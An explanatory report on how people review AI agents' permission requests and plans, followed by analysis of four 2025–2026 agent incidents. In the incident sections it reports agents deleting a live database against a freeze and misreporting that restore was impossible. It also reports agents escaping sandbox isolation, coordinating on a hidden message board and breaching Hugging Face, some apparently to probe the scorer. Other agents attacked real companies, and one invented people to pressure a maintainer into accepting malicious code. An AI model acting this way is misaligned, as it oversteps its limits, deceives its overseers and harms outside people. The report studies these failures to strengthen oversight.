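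Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of harmful requests when such requests are rare, apart from any effect of repetition. Someone who has seen 200 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and may read it only closely enough to confirm that. Experiments in which half the requests are harmful could therefore make reviewers look much better than they would be at work. None of the agent experiments described here varied the share of harmful requests to test this.

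The habituation research lets us predict with some confidence that people will pay less attention to agent prompts that look alike. It is weaker evidence about how people read plans, because each plan is worded differently and can't be sensibly approved at a glance.

### What a fuller prompt costs in time

Reviewers also approve harmful requests because the prompt leaves out information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain any command.

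*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when prompts include more information. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is correct and the file has an ordinary name, but the agent built it from the raw invoices. A reviewer who sees only the final request can't know this.

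The experiment gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and compared four versions of the prompt.

| Contents of the prompt | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Median time |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original limits and a full log of the run | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
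| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the combined effect may have helped a little more, but the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. The statement did save people about five seconds per decision. People found both fuller versions much more demanding than the short description.

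At these rates, a reviewer who read the short description for each of the 1,000 requests in the earlier example would stop between four and five of the 10 harmful requests and about 80 harmless ones, in roughly four and a half hours. With the fullest version, the reviewer would stop between seven and eight harmful requests and 140 harmless ones, in a little over nine hours. The extra time is easy to justify if one of the three additional harmful requests would have caused the loss of a customer database, but hard to justify for everyday programming.

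Even that comparison assumes that the reviewer stays as attentive for 1,000 requests as the volunteers did for 12. A tired reviewer may skip the extra text in a fuller prompt, so the prompt's advantage might shrink or disappear over a long day.

### One plan instead of many prompts

A plan-then-approve workflow replaces many short reviews with one longer one. If a run would trigger 40 prompts, a reviewer would spend about 11 minutes on them at 16 seconds each, or about 22 minutes at 33 seconds each. A plan that takes ten minutes to read would take no more of the reviewer's time. It would also interrupt the reviewer once instead of 40 times, and the reviewer could choose a quiet moment to read it.

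People seem to engage more with plans than with single permission requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single requests. But a plan contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one because they prefer another approach, not because they have noticed a danger. Like the 93% figure, the 39% doesn't measure how often reviewers catch dangers. In the largest experiment on plans, most of the people who had to accept an unworkable currency-exchange plan trusted it, even though they had seen only a handful of plans.

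*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes per-action oversight as already showing strain and lists plan review as one alternative. Plan review requires fewer approvals, but it can replace the 40 prompts only if the reviewer can do without them. If the operator keeps all 40 as well, the review adds to the workload, and the reviewer may take later requests less seriously because they have already approved the plan.

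Plan reviews could also become routine. The construction workers who had to complete three hazard cards a day soon filled them in without looking at the site, and a single agent run can produce far more prompts than that. Agents tend to write plans in the same format and confident tone, so a database administrator who approves ten a day may begin to skim them. No study described here measured how the hit rate changes between a reviewer's first plan and the two-hundredth. For now, it is reasonable to prefer plan reviews because they require fewer approvals, but it is not known whether they reduce fatigue.

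Handling prompts and plans is only part of supervising agents, and the rest of the work may tire a reviewer before the first request of the day arrives. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding was understanding code they hadn't written, followed by keeping track of changes across files, sessions and agents.

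### Fewer requests and risk tiers

Automated reviewers have reduced how often agents interrupt people. Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with auto-review than with manual approval, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that only about 7% of chats using Cursor's similar feature interrupt the user at all. These figures count interruptions, so they don't show whether people examine the remaining requests more carefully.

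*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or deleting an old timesheet. One group was asked to approve every action. For another, a model allowed eight safe actions and referred the other ten for approval. The third group wrote their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

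| | Approved every action | A model passed safe actions | Wrote their own rules |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 gave people about 12 seconds per decision instead of 8, but they stopped no more of the overreaching actions. The session lasted only about 11 minutes, which is probably too short for fatigue to set in, so reducing fatigue could do little. Some approvals may also have been deliberate. For example, almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

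The people who wrote their own rules did worst, mainly because they put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, although Yan didn't test this explanation. Recruitment for this group also continued after random assignment had ended. For a high-stakes run, it is safer to decide beforehand, for example by giving the agent an account without permission to delete.

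Risk tiers could still help by raising the share of harmful requests among those a person sees. If auto mode, with its 83% hit rate and 0.4% false alarm rate, screened the 1,000 requests in the example, it would flag about eight harmful ones and four harmless ones. A person could review those 12 in an hour, at five minutes each. Nearly two harmful requests would never reach the person, so irreversible actions should go to a human reviewer even when the model doesn't flag them.

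### Changing appearance, forced delays and planted tests

Varying the look of a warning slows habituation. At the end of the three-week field experiment, nearly 80% of people shown warnings with a changing, animated design still heeded them, compared with 55% of those shown a fixed design. In Vance and colleagues' five-day brain-scanning study, the advantage of changing designs lasted all week.

Design can also push people towards the safe choice. When Google redesigned Chrome's warning about insecure connections to do this, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. But the safe response to a browser warning is nearly always to turn back, whereas most permission prompts should be approved. A design that makes people refuse more often could raise the false alarm rate as much as the hit rate. Nobody has tested either change on agents' requests while measuring both rates.

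A forced delay, such as an "approve" button that stays grey for ten seconds, would add almost three hours over 1,000 requests. None of the studies described here measured whether a delay leads people to catch more harmful requests. *Habituation at the Gate* gives some reason to doubt that it would. The median time between an agent submitting code and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but reviewers wrote fewer comments, so a longer wait evidently doesn't ensure closer reading. It might be better to have the reviewer spend the ten seconds stating the main danger, as a surgeon does before an operation.

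Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags. An organisation could similarly plant dangerous commands among agents' requests, as Anthropic did with its testers. This measures the reviewer's hit rate, the share of planted commands they catch, which can't be calculated from the number of approvals. Reviewing 20 planted commands takes only a few minutes, but such a small sample gives a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches eight of 20, the true hit rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 64%. If they catch 40 of 100, the range narrows to 30% to 50%.

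Planted tests might also keep reviewers alert, because reviewers would see harmful requests more often and could learn from the ones they miss, as participants in the experiment with planted code errors may have done. The effect has not been tested over months, and reviewers may learn to recognise planted requests that look artificial. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals from the same person. Both measures are also untested, but they take little effort.

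The same method would work for plans. A team could take the approved plan for archiving old customer records, put back the deletion step and the imported customers, and send it to the administrator on an ordinary afternoon. The software would have to make sure that approving the plan didn't start anything.

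## Agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 and what a review could have caught

In four cases in 2025 and 2026, agents deleted real data, broke into other organisations' systems, or tried to trick a stranger into accepting malicious code. Much of what went wrong resulted from choices people made before the runs began, about what the agent could access and what its instructions would say. A reviewer could have questioned several of those choices. Reviewing the agent's own plan would have revealed less, because the agents that went after outside targets mostly did so after getting stuck on their assigned task.

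Three of the cases were cybersecurity tests, in which an organisation tells an agent to attack simulated systems to find out how well it can hack. Testers often turn off the usual safeguards so that blocked requests don't hide what the model can do. They use the same set-up for hundreds or thousands of runs, so one review could cover them all.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. But the agent could still write to the live database, because Replit did not yet automatically separate the development and live databases.

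According to Lemkin's posts on X, the agent deleted the live data anyway and then told him a restore was impossible, but it worked when he tried it.

A database administrator could have seen the main weakness beforehand. The agent could delete live data, and the only safeguard was an instruction in a conversation. Finding out whether the backup worked would have taken a test restore. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would ignore the freeze that day, but a reviewer wouldn't have needed to, because a run is already high-stakes if one ignored instruction can destroy the data.

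Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the deletion should never have been possible. He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, and a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. In this mode, the software enforces a freeze instead of relying on the agent to obey a request, but the freeze ends when the user clicks "Start building". Separating the databases still protects the live data after that click, so it addresses the cause of this accident more directly.

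### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI uses the ExploitGym test to measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the agents being tested in sandboxes without direct internet access, but let them fetch software packages from a shared internal server. It left out the filters, standing instructions and auto-review that its customers' agents have. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, later did most of the damage.

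OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the package server as an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the package server had crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, closed the routes they knew about, and started using a rebuilt one. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

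Agents were back on the internet within about a day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

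Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July.

The agents got out through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the server's maker knew about, so nobody could have found those flaws by reading a plan. But a review could still have considered the agents' behaviour. By 7 July, responders knew that someone had seized control of the server, and they had already linked suspicious activity on it to this evaluation. The restart was therefore the clearest missed opportunity to require a new approval. A reviewer could have asked why the safeguards were still off without predicting the next flaw.

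Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand at the time why the message board mattered. A reviewer with the same information might well have approved the restart too.

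A simple technical check might also have given the wrong answer. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July, so the server would probably have passed a basic connection test. Telling a model to try to escape would have been a better test, since agents found a new route about 35 hours later. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and a short trial with a handful could have missed the route.

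### Impossible tasks

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

ExploitGym had already said that some of its tasks might be impossible. A reviewer who knew this could have asked what a very persistent agent would do when it had no legitimate way to succeed. To identify the 198 tasks, the reviewer would have had to check past results.

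An unsolved task may be impossible or just very hard. Removing all the unsolved tasks would have removed the hard ones too, and those are where a new model can show that it is better than its predecessors. Wijk and colleagues point out that it isn't always easy to determine whether someone can exploit a particular flaw. Instead of removing the unsolved tasks, OpenAI could have run them separately, in small numbers, with someone watching, and told the agent that it could give up.

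The time limit was another visible choice. OpenAI allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do, and found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. A reviewer could have asked for a lower limit on the first few runs.

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree somewhat about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended method. If Wijk and colleagues are right, keeping the solutions out of reach would not have removed the motive.

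### The hundredfold drop

After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments on a model with the software and standing instructions that customers get in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI reports that with either set-up, the rate at which the model compromised systems outside ExploitGym's boundaries could fall by a factor of more than 100.

This is the case's most useful finding for designing a review, because a reviewer can see whether a run has standing instructions. Restoring them also needn't defeat the purpose of a hacking test, as a filter that blocks all hacking would, because an agent told to stay within bounds can still attack its assigned target.

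A hundredfold drop was the best result, though, and even that may not be enough at this scale. If it had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked. Those seven might still have done serious damage, because one agent set up the main message board, and others quickly found it and shared what they had learned. The instructions would have justified expecting fewer attacks but not relaxing the isolation.

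### Claude tests with an open internet connection

Irregular, a company that builds simulated networks for agents to attack, helped Anthropic with some of its tests. The agents had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional organisation, and the prompts set no limits on where they could look for it. Anthropic told the agents that they were in a simulation without internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the two companies had misunderstood each other and that the machines were online.

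Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026 and a fourth in September.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials stolen from one of them | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
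| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after it realised the target was real |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

Nobody at Anthropic noticed the incidents at the time. The company found the first three after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 runs. Two of the three affected organisations had not detected anything when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

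A reviewer who tried to open an outside website from the test machine would have discovered the open connection in seconds. Reading the documents would not have revealed it, because they described a sealed environment. Watching a few trial runs would probably not have helped either, because only six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, led to one of the first three incidents.

OpenAI had the same problem with the same supplier. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models, also in an Irregular test that was supposed to be offline, broke into a real website whose address matched the fictional target's name. An operator that relies on a supplier's assurance can repeat the supplier's mistake, so the operator needs to run the connection test itself.

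A review before the run could have caught other causes. A web search for the fictional company's name would have turned up the real company. A careful reader could have noticed that the prompt didn't specify which systems the agent could attack. The prompt also described internet access as unavailable but didn't forbid it, so an agent that found an open connection had no instruction not to use it. Based on the Opus 4.6 case, a reviewer might also ask whether the agent has a way to stop when it can't complete the task.

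It was much harder to foresee what the models would do once they were online. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised that view. The company now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the target was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

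The one encouraging result was partly luck. Anthropic had noted in July that its most recent model stopped on its own, but in most of the later re-runs that model continued the attack.

Anthropic's tests before release had not shown any sign of behavior this severe, so a reviewer would have had no result to cite. The company now tests models on a misconfigured challenge that cannot be solved within its limits. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A reviewer could use such figures to decide which model may run with what access. However, Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have occurred if the test machines had been offline as intended.

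### AISI's cyber test

AISI, the British government institute, deliberately left internet access on so that the agents could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. It also turned off the model developers' filters and used virtual machines to separate the agents from its other systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

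Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, the agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

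AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the agent from succeeding.

The open internet connection was easy to see. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so a reviewer could have asked why this one needed an exception. A reviewer could also have noticed that the prompt gave no rules for using the internet, though it named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, as OpenAI reports.

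Some runs had a fault that would have taken more work to find. A misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its limits. Someone who tried to follow the intended route using only the prompt should have discovered this. The fault doesn't fully explain the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in runs with the right information. In the replay by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. This is another reason to doubt that better information would have been enough to prevent the misbehavior.

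A short supervised trial would have been far more useful here than in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. At that rate, someone who watched ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of seeing at least one agent go after a real target. The true chance may have been lower, because some later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left online. But AISI would still have learned more from a few supervised runs than it could from its experience with older models.

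It is less certain that a reviewer would have objected to the set-up on paper. AISI describes open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in this type of testing, and a colleague who had approved the same settings many times without incident would have had little reason to object. A rule requiring a new decision for every more capable model would have applied even if nobody felt uneasy.

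### The causes sorted by visibility

This table sorts the main causes by what it would have taken to find them before the run.

| Case | Visible in a review | Visible only with a technical check | Not visible |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Replit | The agent could delete live data, and only an instruction told it not to | Whether the backup would restore | That the agent would ignore the freeze |
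| OpenAI | The earlier break-outs, the missing safeguards and instructions, the large reasoning budget | Which tasks no model had solved, and whether agents could exchange messages | The unknown software flaws, and the scale of the agents' cooperation |
| Claude tests | No limits on where to search, and a fictional target with a real company's name | The open internet connection | How each model would interpret signs that its target was real |
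| AISI | Open internet access without rules for its use, based on a judgement about weaker models | The faulty prompts in some runs | That an agent would invent people to deceive a maintainer |

A cause counts as "visible" if a reviewer could have found it, even if the reviewer might not have understood its importance or stopped the run. OpenAI's earlier break-outs belong in the first column only if the security team's findings reach whoever approves the restart.

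The first two columns describe permissions, instructions, tasks and connections, which the operator controls and an agent probably wouldn't have put in its plan. A plan such as "explore the network, find a weakness, retrieve the data" would have looked the same in a sealed test and in one with an open connection. For runs of this kind, reviewers therefore have a much higher chance (v) of seeing the cause of the harm in what they read if they examine the whole set-up than if they read only the plan.

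Some of these causes mattered more than others. Cutting off internet access would have prevented the Claude and AISI incidents almost entirely. Rewording the prompts might have reduced the number of attacks but would not have guaranteed stopping them all. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection to cut off, so no single fix would clearly have been enough.

### What the organisations changed

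All three organisations tightened both the preparation for a run and the controls on it once it starts.

| Organisation | Before a run | During a run |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Anthropic | Verify that the sandbox is sealed, have the model try to escape, confirm that the task is solvable, and state the limits | A monitor that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person |
| OpenAI | Decide on live internet access case by case, test the sandboxes regularly, and clear each type of work separately before it restarts | Two independent layers of network isolation, and monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions |
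| AISI | Justify any internet access, and check that the task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route | Finer network controls, and a monitor that can flag or block actions outside the limits |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most detailed list of checks before a run. Before the evaluation, the model being tested examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to break out. It does so under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and is told to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic recommends doing this at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, and a rare escape would not show up in a few attempts.

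Anthropic also wants limits phrased as instructions, because "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has misconfigured the machine, when "You do not have internet access" would be false. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, and it follows them itself. These practices don't apply to customers who use its ordinary models. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its limits.

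Each of these checks addresses a different failure, so an organisation that adopted only one would still be exposed to the others. Verifying that the environment was sealed would have caught Irregular's open connection but would not have helped AISI, which had opened its connection on purpose. A solvability check is relevant to both the tasks that led OpenAI's agents to the message board and AISI's faulty prompts.

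On 27 June, staff on call let a suspicious run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since made a change that would have directly affected that decision. Teams that receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. The new procedure puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue a run, and any pre-execution review could adopt the same rule.

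Monitoring might have helped more in this case than any review before the run. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents but had focused much less on research work like ExploitGym. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly for days, but OpenAI expanded the system after learning what to look for. In tests on recordings of the same runs, Auto-review also flagged most of the dangerous actions.

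The lack of earlier checks led to serious disruption for the organisations. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that AISI could resume most of its evaluation work. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model, and Axios reported in August that it had delayed the release of its next model, Astra. Testing a connection and looking up the unsolved tasks takes a day or two, which is small compared with these losses. But that comparison holds only for the evaluations that went wrong, and the same checks also take time on the many that would have gone well.

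In its follow-up, AISI (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI doesn't expect better-behaved models to remove the need for the technical barriers.

### Independent investigations

Most of what is known about the decisions before these runs comes from the organisations that made them. The main exception is the investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the agents' reasoning. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

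The investigators' report confirms that cheating usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible. But it mainly covers 7 to 13 July and does not examine OpenAI's investigation process or planned remedies, so it can't settle whether someone should have stopped the tests in June or refused the restart. The account of those decisions comes from OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though the investigators say that, apart from cases they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

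Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can examine runs from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Before the investigation began, Anthropic was assembling records for METR when it found a set of runs that its first search had missed, and these contained the fourth incident. A much wider search of 481 million records then found no others as serious. AISI also said it intended to have METR review its incident.

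### Hindsight and missing successes

These four cases are known because they went wrong. If a reviewer at another company removed an agent's access to the live database in a similar set-up, nobody wrote a report about it. Nobody has counted the reviews that approved a dangerous run that happened to end well, either. The cases can show what kinds of causes a review might find, but not how often reviews catch them.

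Knowing the outcome also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Before the alert of 27 June, the on-call staff may have seen many alerts about hacking tests that came to nothing. Without knowing how many, we can't tell whether the staff were careless or made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

Refusing AISI's test because of its open internet connection would have stopped all ten harmful runs, but also all 112 harmless ones. Approving the test with restricted internet access would have been a better decision, since it could have kept most of the value of the harmless runs.

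People did review some of the relevant material in time, with mixed results. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its model training environments and had each one checked. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs. This is good evidence that a compulsory check finds real faults, although nobody knows how much harm the repairs prevented. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

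The sample is also unusual in that, in three of the four cases, the operator had told a highly capable model to hack something and had switched off safeguards that customers normally get. An online shop that wants to archive old customer records has more in common with Lemkin than with AISI. We don't know how many comparable accidents happen in ordinary companies, and Anthropic's experience suggests that both the operator and the victim can miss one for months.

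A fairer test would give reviewers the set-ups of past runs, including many that ended without trouble, with anything that reveals the outcome removed. The reviewers would then decide which runs they would have approved, and on what conditions. Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI all have the records to do this, and the results would give a hit rate and a false alarm rate.
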